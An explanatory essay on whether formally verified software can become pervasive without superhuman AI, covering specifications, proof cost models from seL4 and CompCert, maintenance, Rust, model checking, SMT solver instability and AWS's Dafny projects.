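# Whether formally verified software can become widespread without superhuman AI

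## What formal verification proves, and what the question asks

Formal verification means giving a machine-checked proof that a program satisfies a precise statement of what it should do. Researchers were using theorem provers on programs by the early 1970s, according to *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?*, a history of the field by Wayne, a specialist in formal specification. The best-known verified programs include seL4, an operating-system kernel, and CompCert, a C compiler. Most other software has no such proof. Its developers test it, fix the faults that turn up, and ship the next version. People disagree about whether verification can spread to software in general, and about whether that would require AI that outperforms human experts.

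### Program, specification, proof, checker

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must or must not do. A proof is a chain of logical steps showing that the program satisfies the specification on every input the specification covers. A proof checker is a small program that goes through those steps and accepts or rejects the proof. The result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof, which is why AI suits the work so well. Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that a language model can propose a thousand bad proofs and waste only time.

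The guarantee still depends on things that nobody has proved. If the compiler mistranslates the program or the processor malfunctions, the running system can fail even though the proof is valid. Everything the guarantee assumes in this way is usually called the trusted base: the specification, the checker, the compiler, the runtime and the hardware.

A test, by contrast, runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A function that sorts ten 32-bit integers has 2^320 possible inputs, roughly 10^96, so nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. Donaldson quotes the remark in a memoir of leaving verification for fuzzing, which is testing on masses of randomly generated inputs. He switched because he could fuzz projects of millions of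 lines and find real bugs in them, while verification rarely worked on anything near that size. A proof covers all 2^320 inputs at once because it is derived from the program's text, without running it.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

Sorting shows both how such a proof works and how it can fail to establish what the user wants. Suppose the specification requires the output to be in order, meaning that whenever position i comes before position j, the element at i is no larger than the element at j. Insertion sort builds its result by inserting elements one at a time into a list that is already in order. The list starts empty, and an empty list is in order. If a list is in order and the program inserts a new element after everything smaller and before everything larger, the longer list is also in order. By induction, the result is in order for an input of any length.

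A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list also satisfies the specification, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A checker will correctly accept the proof, since the specification doesn't require the output to contain the same elements as the input, which everybody takes for granted about sorting.

Obvious repairs can fail too. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input rules out the empty list, but a lecture slide from the University of Washington, *Another classic mis-specification*, gives a program that overwrites an array of n elements with the numbers 1 to n. That output is in order and has the right length. Requiring the output to have the same members as the input is better, yet still lets a program throw away duplicates, a gap that the tutorial for the verification language F-star leaves open on purpose in its *Case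 Study* of quicksort and asks the student to close. What works is to require that the output rearrange the input, with every value occurring as often as before. Sullivan, in *Week 9*, of a course on the proof assistant Lean, defines a correct sort this way. In ordinary notation:

for every list xs, Sorted(sort(xs)) and Permutation(sort(xs), xs)

Even this formula may leave out something a user wants. A clerk who sorts invoices by date may expect invoices from the same day to stay in their old order, and the formula does not require that. It also does not limit how much time or memory the function uses.

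A proof cannot show that a formal specification matches what people want from the software. The Princeton University textbook chapter *Insertion Sort* states that "you can't prove that you have the right specification." One can still look for signs of error. The chapter defines "in order" in two ways, once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing every pair of positions, and has the student prove that the definitions agree. This raises confidence in the specification, but both definitions could omit the same thing. Engineers use the term "validation" for checking whether a statement captures the intended requirement. *ProofStudio* (2026), a paper on a browser interface for proof assistants, treats validation as a separate concern that remains after a checker has accepted the proof.

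Writing a specification and proving that code meets it are separate tasks, but the Princeton exercise also shows that the way people write the specification partly determines how much work the proof takes. The two definitions are logically equivalent, but proving insertion sort correct from the neighbour version is easy, while the chapter's author needed a long and complicated proof to do it directly from the other.

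### Two ways of producing a proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person writes the argument in a formal language and the software checks each step. The argument can be as intricate as the program requires, as long as someone is willing to write it. The level of detail surprises newcomers. Wayne gives the example that users must prove, import from a library or assume even the rule that a + (b + c) equals (a + b) + c. Assuming it can be dangerous because, in C++, adding 1 to the largest representable integer has no defined result. The order of the additions can therefore matter, and a proof that assumed this rule would be wrong about the program.

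The other approach mostly hides the proof from the programmer. In a language such as Dafny, the programmer annotates the code with preconditions (what must hold when a function starts), postconditions (what must hold when it finishes) and invariants (what stays true throughout a loop or the life of a data structure). For a loop that sorts an array from left to right, part of the invariant would be "the elements handled so far are in order". The tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides many such formulas automatically. This can save a lot of work. In the University of Maryland's *Sorting*, a set of Dafny course notes, the lemma that inserting an element into an ordered list leaves it ordered has an empty proof, because the tool finds the induction unaided. Sullivan's proof of the corresponding lemma in Lean takes more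 than twenty lines. But when the solver fails, the programmer gets little indication of why. Donaldson reports that even renaming a variable can make a working proof fail.

### What "feasible", "pervasive" and "superhuman" mean

People who argue about whether widespread verification is feasible often mean different things by "feasible". The weakest meaning is *possible in principle*. Most interesting properties of programs with unbounded memory are undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. This limit applies to AI as well as to people. But people can still verify particular programs, including some complicated and useful ones, such as seL4 and CompCert.

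*Affordable* is a stronger condition. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the verification company Galois, distinguishes what is difficult from what is merely expensive. It imagines aliens threatening to destroy humanity unless it produces a fully verified version of GCC, a very large compiler, within a year. Governments spend enormous sums, hire huge numbers of mathematicians, and succeed. A verified GCC is therefore possible, but nobody would pay for it without the threat. Prices can change, however. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), which describes one project run with many AI agents, argues that at AI speed verification is no longer an overhead and becomes necessary for productive work.

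*Adopted* is a stronger claim still, because people decline many things they could afford. Wayne observes that most developners do not use formal methods, even in high-assurance fields such as medical devices and aircraft. A forecast of adoption has to account for habit, deadlines and buyers who often find well-tested software good enough.

"Pervasive" also comes in degrees. In the most modest sense, critical components have proofs, including kernels, compilers, cryptographic libraries and access-control code. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes verification as already protecting a narrow set of such components while the software around them ships unverified. A much broader sense covers all security-relevant code, meaning any code an attacker could exploit, such as browsers, device drivers and every program that reads untrusted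 files. The broadest sense covers most software, including payroll systems, games, shop websites and office scripts. Someone can expect critical components to have proofs within a decade and consistently believe that most software never will.

As for "superhuman", AI might exceed human experts in three respects, and each would remove a different obstacle.

- It might exceed them in volume and speed. A system that proves no theorem a good engineer couldn't prove, but does so in ten thousand places at once, would qualify.
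- It might be better at finding proofs, and succeed where experts give up.
- It might be better at working out what people want, and so write the specification that a program's users would endorse if they understood it.

A proof checker rejects wrong proofs however many it receives, so it remains reliable as proofs become more numerous and proof search improves. It can't detect a specification that misstates what people want, because code can be proved to meet a mistaken specification. AI may also become good at finding proofs and at writing correct specifications at different times. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues, AI agents did far better when they received a correct specification than when they had to write their own.

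### The exchange of 2023

In August 2023 George Hotz, a programmer famous for breaking into locked devices, debated AI risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity. In *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, Miessler (2023) summarized Hotz's case as the claim that people will have time to adjust, and Yudkowsky's as the claim that humanity is doomed unless it limits, controls or destroys its computing infrastructure for AI. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, one commenter wrote that the world's software has enough undiscovered holes to let an attacker into almost any valuable target.

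The answer was formally proven software. Its proponent conceded that Hotz had tried verification and found it absurdly labour-intensive, and proposed that AIs do the work instead. They would go through all existing software "module by module" and translate it into a formal definition of what its owners meant, and humans would inspect the result. Other captive AIs would then attack it with full access to the source code and the compiler, which would not help them if the work was sound. Because Dafny programs pass through an ordinary compiler, the proponent concluded that somebody would have to rewrite the compilers too.

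One objection was that a proof gives security only along particular lines of attack. The proponent answered that those lines are classes of software error, and that tools could in time cover every class a programming language permits. Another objection was that real hardware never behaves exactly like the idealised machine in a proof. The objection that matters most here was that getting things formally specified is "insanely difficult" and therefore impractical, so, the commenter wrote, "pervasive verified software is impossible without some superhuman help." A linked essay offered in support, Wayne's *Why Specifications Don't Compose*, discusses why two specifications cannot be joined as easily as two programs while keeping every property of both. For example, "Only a deposit or a withdrawal changes the balance" holds for a bank account until somebody adds a module that pays interest.

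Both commenters look to AI, but for different reasons. The proponent complained about the labour involved, while the other commenter thinks the difficulty lies in specification. If so, an AI that could prove anything put to it would not make verified software widespread by that ability alone. It would also have to help work out what people want. The proponent had already assumed this without dwelling on it, since translating a program into what its owners *meant* is different from translating what it does. Old code contains its programmers' mistakes as well as their intentions, and a faithful translation would keep both.

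The reply's evidence also doesn't justify going from "unpractical" to "impossible". It shows that verification is difficult and expensive, which supports at most the claim that nobody will pay for pervasive verification at the price of human labor. The reply also doesn't specify how much software "pervasive" covers, which matters because the claim is much more plausible for payroll systems and shop websites than for cryptographic libraries.

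This exchange mixes two older arguments. In *Verified software*, Hoare and Misra (2005) argued that computer scientists already understood how to describe what programs do and why they work, and that automatic verification could extend its benefits well beyond the moderate-sized critical programs that people had verified by hand. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued in a 1979 critique that verification is hard to justify at all, partly because real programs are complex to specify.

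The proof-cost argument is that proving real programs correct takes so much skilled labour that people can do it for only a small share of the software they write. On this view, only advanced AI can supply the missing labour, so verification will stay rare without it.

The specification argument is that most software has no precise statement of correct behaviour, and that its makers and users often could not supply one. A proof has to show that software meets such a statement, so on this argument verification will stay rare however easy proofs become to produce.

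The 2023 reply takes its premise from the specification argument and its conclusion from the proof-cost argument. The conclusion follows from the premise only if AI can supply the specifications too.

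## The argument that human proof labour cannot scale

The proof-cost argument rests on four claims about most software:

1. Proving a program correct takes far more work than writing it.
2. The work grows faster than the program.
3. Few people are able to do it.
4. Bugs cost the program's owner less than a proof would.

Someone who accepts all four should expect verification to remain limited to small programs whose failure would be very expensive, at least while people write the proofs. Much of the evidence comes from seL4, because its team recorded its labour.

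### What seL4 and CompCert cost

The seL4 team completed its main proof in 2009. People usually sum it up as 8,700 lines of C, 200,000 lines of Isabelle and 20 person-years. Gernot Heiser, a member of the team, argues in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) that these figures overstate the work. People wrote about 165,000 of the lines of Isabelle, and tools generated the rest. Of the 20 person-years, 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, which leaves 11 for seL4 itself. But the team left out the code that starts the machine, so the proof covers only 7,500 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

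Even on the lower figures, proof took most of the labour. Designing, writing and testing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, a fifth of the labour spent proving it correct. The team thought it could do the same for a similar kernel with 6 person-years of proof, or 8 including the kernel itself.

The team wrote an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour and a more detailed design, then proved that the design satisfies the specification and that the C code follows the design. The first proof took 8 person-years, and about 80% of that effort went into more than 150 invariants. One is that whenever a kernel object refers to another, the kernel can trace the reference back from the second to the first. The kernel needs this to delete an object safely, because it has to clear every reference to that object.

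Writing the abstract specification, by contrast, took about four person-months. For this one program, specification took far less work than proof, though it was a favourable case because the people who wrote the specification worked alongside the kernel's designers. Nearly all of the 200,000 lines of Isabelle are proof, and the abstract specification has 4,900. Cadar and Roychoudhury (2025), in *AI for Program Verification*, count the 200,000 lines as specification, which would make seL4 a leading example for the specification argument.

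CompCert has a similar breakdown. Donaldson divides its 42,000 lines of Coq into about 6,000 for the compiler, 4,000 defining what programs in each language mean, and 32,000 for the correctness proof. The last figure overstates the amount of proof. Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues found in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* that proofs in the strict sense fill only 44% of the text, and the statements of lemmas and supporting definitions fill another 21%. The work took 6 person-years, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on protecting software from AI-assisted attacks.

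Heiser warns against ranking projects by lines of proof per line of code, because a more demanding specification needs a longer proof of the same code. His sizes for four pieces of verified systems software, in thousands of lines, are these:

| System | Code | Specification | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 |
| CertiKOS | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 |
| SeKVM | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 |
| Ironclad | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 |

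All four projects have several times as much proof as code. Ironclad, which was developed using Dafny, has the lowest ratio, about five to one. Heiser thinks automated tools like Dafny save a lot of work when they succeed, but he doesn't expect them to handle anything as complex as seL4 soon.

### Why proof grows faster than code

*Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015) looked for a way to predict a proof's length before anyone wrote it. The study used 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from four parts of the seL4 work and from two other large software proofs. Together these contain about 215,000 lines.

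Statement size is the number of different definitions a lemma's statement uses, directly or through other definitions. Proof size is the number of lines in the lemma's proof and in the proofs of all the lemmas it relies on, directly or indirectly. Without those other proofs, a one-line corollary of an enormous theorem would seem to take very little work. In all six projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. For seL4's invariant proofs, the fitted curve accounts for about 94% of the variation.

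The researchers arrived at that figure by leaving out any definition that the proof never used, because engineers often state a lemma in more detail than its proof needs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the correlation is usually much weaker without this step. Strictly speaking, nobody knows which definitions a proof will use until the proof exists, but Klein and colleagues say that an engineer who knows the subject could strike out the obviously irrelevant ones beforehand.

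The quadratic growth plausibly arises because every operation in a program has to preserve every invariant. Ten operations and ten invariants require a hundred checks. If the program doubles in size and has twenty of each, it requires four hundred. Heiser calls the result highly intuitive for much this reason. The seL4 team saw this effect when it added features to the kernel. The old invariants needed only small adjustments, but the new code brought many new ones, and the team had to show that the whole kernel preserved them. *The Burden of Proof*, by Tan, Donaldson and colleagues, describes a proof about a protocol that keeps processor caches consistent. Its invariant joined nearly 800 conditions and produced over 54,000 separate obligations, almost seventy for each condition.

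The pattern is less regular outside the original six projects. Blanchette and colleagues repeated the analysis on the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library that then held 215 Isabelle developments. About half of them fitted a quadratic curve poorly or had too few lemmas to tell. Software verification fitted best, which is the case that matters here, but even among the good fits the coefficient on the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. For JinjaThreads, a formal treatment of a dialect of Java, the curve is

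lines of proof = 0.12x² + 16.48x + 283

where x is the size of the statement. At x = 100 this gives about 3,100 lines, and the squared term contributes less than the linear one. At x = 1,000 it gives about 137,000, almost all from the squared term. A development in abstract algebra needs about 24,700 lines at x = 100, eight times as many as JinjaThreads. Blanchette and colleagues concluded that nobody can estimate the size of a proof from this measure alone.

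### From a correlation to a forecast

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* nevertheless uses the quadratic relationship to forecast the effort needed to verify large programs. It combines three findings: the specification of each seL4 system call grows in proportion to the C code that implements it, the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved, and effort grows in proportion to the size of the proof. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found the last of these across nine projects connected with seL4.

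Suppose a program has n lines of code. Its specification then has size an, its proof has size b(an)², and the effort is cb(an)², for some constants a, b and c. Nobody needs to know the constants separately, because one finished project fixes their product. If a reference project of L lines took P person-years, a program of n lines takes

E(n) = P(n/L)²

With seL4 rounded to 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, a program of 100,000 lines is ten times as long and needs a hundred times the effort, or 2,000 person-years. A million lines needs 200,000. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4. Even with the cheaper figure of 8 person-years for a repeat, the estimate is 8 × 4,000², or 128 million person-years. A million people would need 128 years. (The 8 includes writing the kernel. Using 6, for the proof alone, gives 96 million, which is no more practical.)

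Because effort grows with the square of program size, making proof easier also has a limited effect on how much people can verify. A 2008 estimate put the effort of developing Linux at 7,500 person-years. By the formula, that much effort would verify about 190,000 lines. If proof took a tenth of the effort, the same person-years would verify about 610,000, only a little over three times as many. In *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Heiser estimated that writing seL4 in Cogent, a language designed for verification, would have saved between a third and a half of the proof effort. Halving the effort is valuable on a project the size of seL4, but on this model it lets the same team verify a program only about 40% longer.

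These numbers are much less solid than the formula makes them look. The essay notes that the calibration uses a single project and leaves out the work of writing specifications. Calibrating on CompCert instead, which the essay gives as 46,000 lines and 6 person-years, cuts the estimate for a 100,000-line program from 2,000 person-years to about 28. But if L counts only the 6,000 lines of the compiler itself, the same 6 person-years give an estimate of about 1,700, roughly sixty times as high.

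The three findings also don't quite fit together. Klein and colleagues, who proposed linking them, say that the measured quantities do not strictly match and that a predictive model is still an open question. The quadratic study counted definitions in lemmas, whereas the comparison with code counted lines of specification for each system call. More seriously, the quadratic relationship describes how lemmas compare within a project, but the model applies it between programs. Heiser's table allows a rough check. Scaling seL4's proof by the square of specification size predicts about 20,000 lines of proof for SeKVM, which has 24,000, and about 13,500 for CertiKOS, which has 95,000.

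The model is therefore weak evidence for any particular number of person-years, but better evidence against extrapolating linearly from seL4 to a browser. Even if proof effort grew linearly, verifying Linux at seL4's original rate would take 80,000 person-years, over ten times the 2008 estimate for developing it.

### Splitting the program into modules

Programmers cope with large systems by dividing them into parts that they can understand separately. If verifiers can do the same, the square loses much of its force. Dividing n lines into k equal modules gives a total of

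k × P((n/k)/L)² = E(n)/k

On seL4's figures, verifying a million lines of code as a single piece would take 200,000 person-years. Splitting the code into 100 independent modules of 10,000 lines each would reduce that to 2,000 person-years (100 × 20), plus the work of specifying the interfaces and proving that the modules work together.

That extra work could be large without cancelling the gain. A hundred modules form 4,950 pairs. Even if every pair needed its own proof that the two modules work together, splitting would remain worthwhile until each of those proofs took 40 person-years, twice the original seL4 effort. The objection to the quadratic forecast is therefore strong wherever a program can actually be divided into modules.

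The seL4 team found it difficult to divide a proof. In a passage that Donaldson quotes, its members write that a proof would ideally divide at clean interfaces that don't change once defined, but that in practice interfaces are "rarely small or stable". They did share the work among several people, which shortens the schedule but doesn't necessarily reduce the total effort, because an invariant about the whole kernel still constrains everyone's part. Heiser doubts that dividing seL4 itself would reduce the effort of verifying it. Almost everything in it is connected to almost everything else, and he says that the supposedly simpler or more modular alternatives he has seen all gave up generality, performance or both.

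A microkernel is an extreme case, however, because its designers deliberately move everything separable out of it, leaving code that is hard to divide. A payroll system or a photo editor probably has more natural boundaries, but nobody has verified enough large applications to say how many more. This uncertainty affects the forecast more than any other. Depending on how well the code divides, verifying a million lines could take something like a large national project or more work than any country would attempt.

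### Keeping a proof up to date

The forecast covers only the first proof of a program that then stays the same. When the program changes, somebody has to repair the proof, and the seL4 team found that the effort required depended heavily on the kind of change.

Small local optimisations took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A new system call that bundled existing ones also took a day to write, and adjusting the proof took less than a week. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months of programming and 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof.

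The most striking case was the reply capability, a single-use permission to answer a message. It changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to re-verify, 17% of the original proof effort. The kernel creates these capabilities on the fly and deletes them straight after use. Earlier proofs had relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, so the team had to prove that those conditions held along many new paths and repair invariants that were no longer true.

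These two changes also provide a small test of the quadratic model. The interrupts and page tables made the design 37% longer, which should have added 88% to the effort, since 1.37² is about 1.88. The team reports 32%. The reply capability made the design 5% longer, which should have added about 10%, but it added 17%. Two cases are too few to settle whether the model holds, and some of the earlier effort may have gone into work that didn't need repeating. Still, the model's estimate was too high for the big change and too low for the small one. How far a change reaches into existing invariants seems to predict the effort better than its length does.

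De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted in 1979 that constant modification would defeat verification. Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 Verification*, partly agree, accepting that change is inevitable and that changing the proofs takes additional work. Bourke, Daum and colleagues, in *Challenges and Experiences in Managing Large-Scale Proofs*, report that maintenance eventually becomes the main activity. A program of under 10,000 lines that gained one feature like the reply capability each month would need about twelve people permanently repairing proofs. Most commercial software is far larger and changes more often.

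Verification also saves some labour. Once the code is verified, programmers no longer have to fix mistakes in how it implements its specification. The proof checker shows which parts of the proof a change has broken, and knowing the invariants sometimes lets programmers simplify the code. The seL4 team once used this knowledge to reduce an optimisation from about twenty lines to one.

### Who can do the work

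Cadar and Roychoudhury write that verification often takes years of PhD-level expertise. Few people have that expertise. By April 2015, after eleven years, 158 people had contributed to the Archive of Formal Proofs, and Blanchette and colleagues found that five of them had written a third of it. The archive covers only one proof assistant, so it understates the number of people who can do this work. But all 158 working full time would have needed almost thirteen years to verify the 100,000-line program in the forecast above.

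Training more people helps more slowly than one might expect. Bourke and colleagues put a typical PhD thesis in Isabelle at about 30,000 lines of proof, so seL4's handwritten proof is as long as five or six theses. By 2012 the project's collection had grown to around 390,000 lines and 22,000 lemmas written by people, and no one could understand all of it in detail. Even an expert newcomer had to find the relevant lemmas before proving anything useful. Checking everything took eight hours, and people could wait hours to see what a change to an early definition had broken.

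However, the shortage is partly a result of low demand. If companies paid for proofs, more students would learn to write them. Klein argued in *Proof Engineering* (2016) that verification just needs to become cheaper and everything else will follow. The scarcity of experts keeps verification from expanding quickly, but its long-run expansion depends more on price.

### When bugs cost less than proof

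A rational owner pays for a proof when they expect the bugs it would prevent to cost more than the proof. The price is fairly well known for seL4, whose team calculated $362 per line for the kernel and proof together, and $127 per line for a repeat. The industry rule of thumb was $1,000 per line for a high grade of security certification that gives less assurance than a proof. Anyone already paying for that kind of certification should find verification attractive.

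Most software owners don't pay for formal verification. Klein and colleagues put its cost at about five times that of good ordinary engineering for embedded systems, while Klein's estimate a year earlier was two to three times. The estimates may differ because one counts a first attempt and the other a repeat. A standard estimating tool puts an ordinary kernel of seL4's size at 4 person-years, compared with 22.7 for the original kernel and proof and 8 for a second one. At the team's labour rates, the first attempt cost about $2.6 million more than an ordinary kernel, and the repeat costs about $550,000 more.

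Nobody has a comparable figure for the cost of the bugs, because it depends on where the software runs. In seL4, student projects and work on a second type of processor had exposed 16 defects before the proof of the C code began in earnest. Verification exposed another 144. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors, but they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or create a security hole. $550,000 is a small price for removing them from a kernel that runs helicopters, but in a program that prints a company's holiday calendar, the same 144 defects might cause a few hours of annoyance, and nobody would ever notice many of them.

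The comparison becomes less favourable to proof as programs get larger. If proof effort grows with the square of program length, a program ten times as long costs ten times as much *per line* to verify, but there is no obvious reason for its bugs to cost ten times as much per line.

The cost of a bug also falls on people other than the software's owner. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of OpenSSL, a free encryption library that a great many other programs rely on. A proof would benefit all of its users, but the work would fall mainly on its maintainers. They could reasonably decline a proof that would save the rest of the world far more than it cost.

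## How far verification goes without AI

Those four claims explain why verification has been rare, but they don't show that only AI could make it common. Engineers were reducing the work needed to prove software correct for decades before language models could write proofs. Some of their methods prove less about each program. Others automate the search for a proof or reduce the amount of code that needs one.

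Every automatic method is limited by undecidability. For example, no tool can determine for every program whether it ever crashes. If one could, we could add a deliberate crash to the end of any program that otherwise never crashes, and use the tool to find out whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine that for every program. A practical tool therefore has to reject some correct programs, ask a person for help or sometimes give no answer.

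### Proofs that the compiler finds

Type checkers prove that a program is free of certain mistakes without the programmer having to write a proof, but they also reject some correct programs. A compiler that rejects code adding a number to a customer's name rules out that mistake in every program it accepts. Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software, extends this kind of checking to memory. In C, a program can release a block of memory and then keep using it, and an attacker who controls what goes into that block next can sometimes take over the program.

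Rust prevents this with its compiler's borrow checker. Every value has one owner, and the program releases the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow a reference to the value, but no reference may outlast it. At any moment, a value can have either many read-only references or a single reference that can change it. The checker examines each function separately and relies only on the declared types of the functions it calls. The work therefore grows roughly in proportion to the program's size, whereas seL4's proofs grew quadratically.

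The rules also exclude some harmless programs. In a doubly linked list, for example, the neighbours on either side of an item both point to it, so it has no single owner. Programmers can mark such code "unsafe" and take responsibility for it themselves. Unsafe code accounts for about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem, according to a 2026 talk by Lean's developers. Safe Rust programs can still crash, such as when they try to read past the end of an array. The borrow checker also doesn't check whether a sorting function puts items in the right order.

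Deeper proofs take less work in Rust. Because safe Rust tightly controls which code can change a value, the Aeneas tool can translate it into mathematical functions in Lean, and the person writing the proof doesn't have to consider how other parts of the program might have changed the same memory. Microsoft is verifying SymCrypt, its core cryptographic library, this way, using the Rust code as its software engineers wrote it.

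### Exploring every state

A model checker searches every state a system can reach for a bad one. If the number of states is finite, the search will end, and nobody has to write a proof. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each have up to 10^10 combinations, which a machine checking a billion per second can cover in ten seconds. Twenty components have up to 10^20, which would take the same machine about 3,000 years.

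Donaldson describes several ways to shrink the search, all of which depend on the system having a convenient structure. If ten identical machines all talk to one another, the checker can ignore which machine is which, which can cut the number of states by a factor of up to 10!, or about 3.6 million. If the machines form a ring, only rotations leave the arrangement unchanged, and the factor is about ten. The checker can also discard detail, but this can produce false alarms, and a tool that restores detail to eliminate them may never finish.

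Donaldson's own tool, GPUVerify, looks for data races in programs for graphics processors. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. The program being checked may have thousands of threads, but a race needs only two, so GPUVerify checks an arbitrary pair and assumes that the rest could have written anything to shared memory. It handled most of the programs in real benchmark collections and found several real races, but it raised false alarms whenever safety depended on what the other threads had actually written. This simplification suits data races, and someone who wants to prove a different property has to find another simplification.

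Highly automated code-level proof can fit into ordinary development. Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* describes a large 2019 project at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in which the number of verified lines and the number of bugs fixed both rose steeply over the first eight months. Donaldson doubts that AI will fundamentally change what is possible for systems with too many states to search, since a language model can't make a state space smaller.

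### Annotations and a solver

With Dafny and similar tools, a person supplies the invariants and an SMT solver does the rest. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in Verus, a verifier for Rust. A function goes through a list `a` and returns a number `ub` that is at least as large as every element. At each step it replaces `ub` with the next element if that element is larger. The programmer supplies the invariant that, before step `i`, `a[j] ≤ ub` for every `j < i`.

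The solver then has to show that a step can't break the invariant. The step replaces ub with ub′, the larger of ub and a[i]. The solver starts by assuming that the invariant fails after the step, which means that a[j] > ub′ for some j ≤ i.

- If j < i, the old invariant gives a[j] ≤ ub, and ub ≤ ub′.
- If j = i, then a[j] = a[i], and a[i] ≤ ub′.

Both cases contradict the assumption, so the invariant still holds. The argument takes a few lines, but the query Verus sends to the solver is about 6,000 lines long because it includes many axioms about standard data types.

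AWS used Dafny to replace the engine that decides whether to allow a customer's request to any of over 200 services. The engine runs more than a billion times a second. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes the four-year project. Verification tools for Java worked poorly on the old engine's code, so the team wrote a new engine in Dafny and built a compiler to turn it into readable Java. The new engine has 2,751 lines of executable Dafny and 11,570 lines of specification and proof. It went into service in 2024 and runs three times as fast as the old one.

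The specification, code and proofs together took a third of the effort, the compiler took another third, and testing and validation took the rest. Even if the proofs had taken no effort, AWS would have saved less than a third of the work. Much of the testing checked whether the specification matched the old engine. When the team ran both engines on live requests, it found seven places where the specification was wrong or incomplete, and no faults in the proofs or tools. In one case, the team had dropped milliseconds from dates to keep the proofs simple, but the old engine used them.

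### When renaming a variable breaks a proof

The solver has the most difficulty with statements that begin "for every j". Such a statement has infinitely many instances, and the solver matches patterns in the query to guess which ones the proof needs. How the query is written can therefore determine whether the solver finds a proof, so renaming a variable can break a proof that worked before. Researchers call this sensitivity to logically irrelevant edits "instability".

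In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how common this instability is, using 17,043 queries from six verification projects. For each query, they tried 60 variants with renamed symbols, 60 with the assertions shuffled and 60 with a different random seed for the solver. They counted a query as unstable if the solver succeeded on roughly 5% to 95% of its variants. With the newest solver they tested, 2.6% of all queries were unstable, and up to 5% in individual projects.

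A project needs all of its proofs to pass, so even these low percentages can cause frequent failures. At 2.6%, a project with 2,000 queries has 52 unstable ones. If an edit disturbed all of them, and each had an independent 5% chance of failing, at least one would fail 93% of the time.

Real edits usually disturb fewer queries, but AWS's experience was not much better. Chakarov and colleagues report that most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, which delayed deployments by up to 14 days. The team added automatic checks for fragile proofs and rewrote the worst ones to leave less for the solver to work out. This reduced the fragile proof obligations from 41 to 4. In the part of the engine that processes text, however, the rewriting lengthened the proofs from 300 lines to 1,100, so the team had to do some of the work that the solver was supposed to save them.

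Other users have had similar trouble. Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experienced Dafny users for *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* and concluded that instability adds a phase to development, in which programmers harden proofs against future changes in the solver. When Verus moved to a newer version of Z3, the solver it relies on, proofs broke in its standard library, its tests and six projects that depend on it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, started Lean in 2013 to combine automatic proof with proofs written by people. Lean's developers say solver proofs had turned out too brittle for whole programs.

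Instability may not have to be this bad. Turing's result means that a solver must fail on some queries, but it doesn't explain why a solver should prove a statement and then fail on the same statement with different names. *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (Cebeci, Bjørner and Candea, 2025) suggests that the cause is often an ordinary engineering fault. The same group's *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) identifies one such fault. To avoid running forever, solvers limit how many rounds of guessing can build on one another, but some count the rounds in a way that can give different results for equivalent queries. On a set of queries chosen for being unstable, correcting the count removed 94% of the cases in which a proof turned into a failure to answer.

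Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues attribute 78% of instability to irrelevant material in the query, which a tool can filter out (*Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*). Shah and colleagues say that none of the earlier remedies fully solves the problem. Still, conventional engineering produced these gains, and there is no obvious reason to think it can't produce more.

Solvers also add to the code that people must trust. Z3 has about 519,000 lines of code, and program verifiers accept its answers without checking a proof. Sundance, the solver that Shah and colleagues built, has under 14,000 lines and produces a checkable proof for every query it solves. It solved 90% of the Verus queries that its developers had set aside for testing. Z3 solved nearly all of them, partly because the queries came from projects that people had already verified with Z3.

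### Generating code from a specification

Deep proofs have reached ordinary users mainly through cryptography, where specifications tend to be short and exact. One common operation multiplies two numbers modulo p = 2^255 − 19. Its specification takes one line:

output ≡ a × b (mod p)

Fast code for this looks very different. On a 64-bit processor, it typically splits each number into five 51-bit pieces. Because 2^255 leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by p, the code can multiply any overflow from the top piece by 19 and add it to the bottom piece. A mistake in carrying between pieces might affect one input in billions, so random testing would probably miss it.

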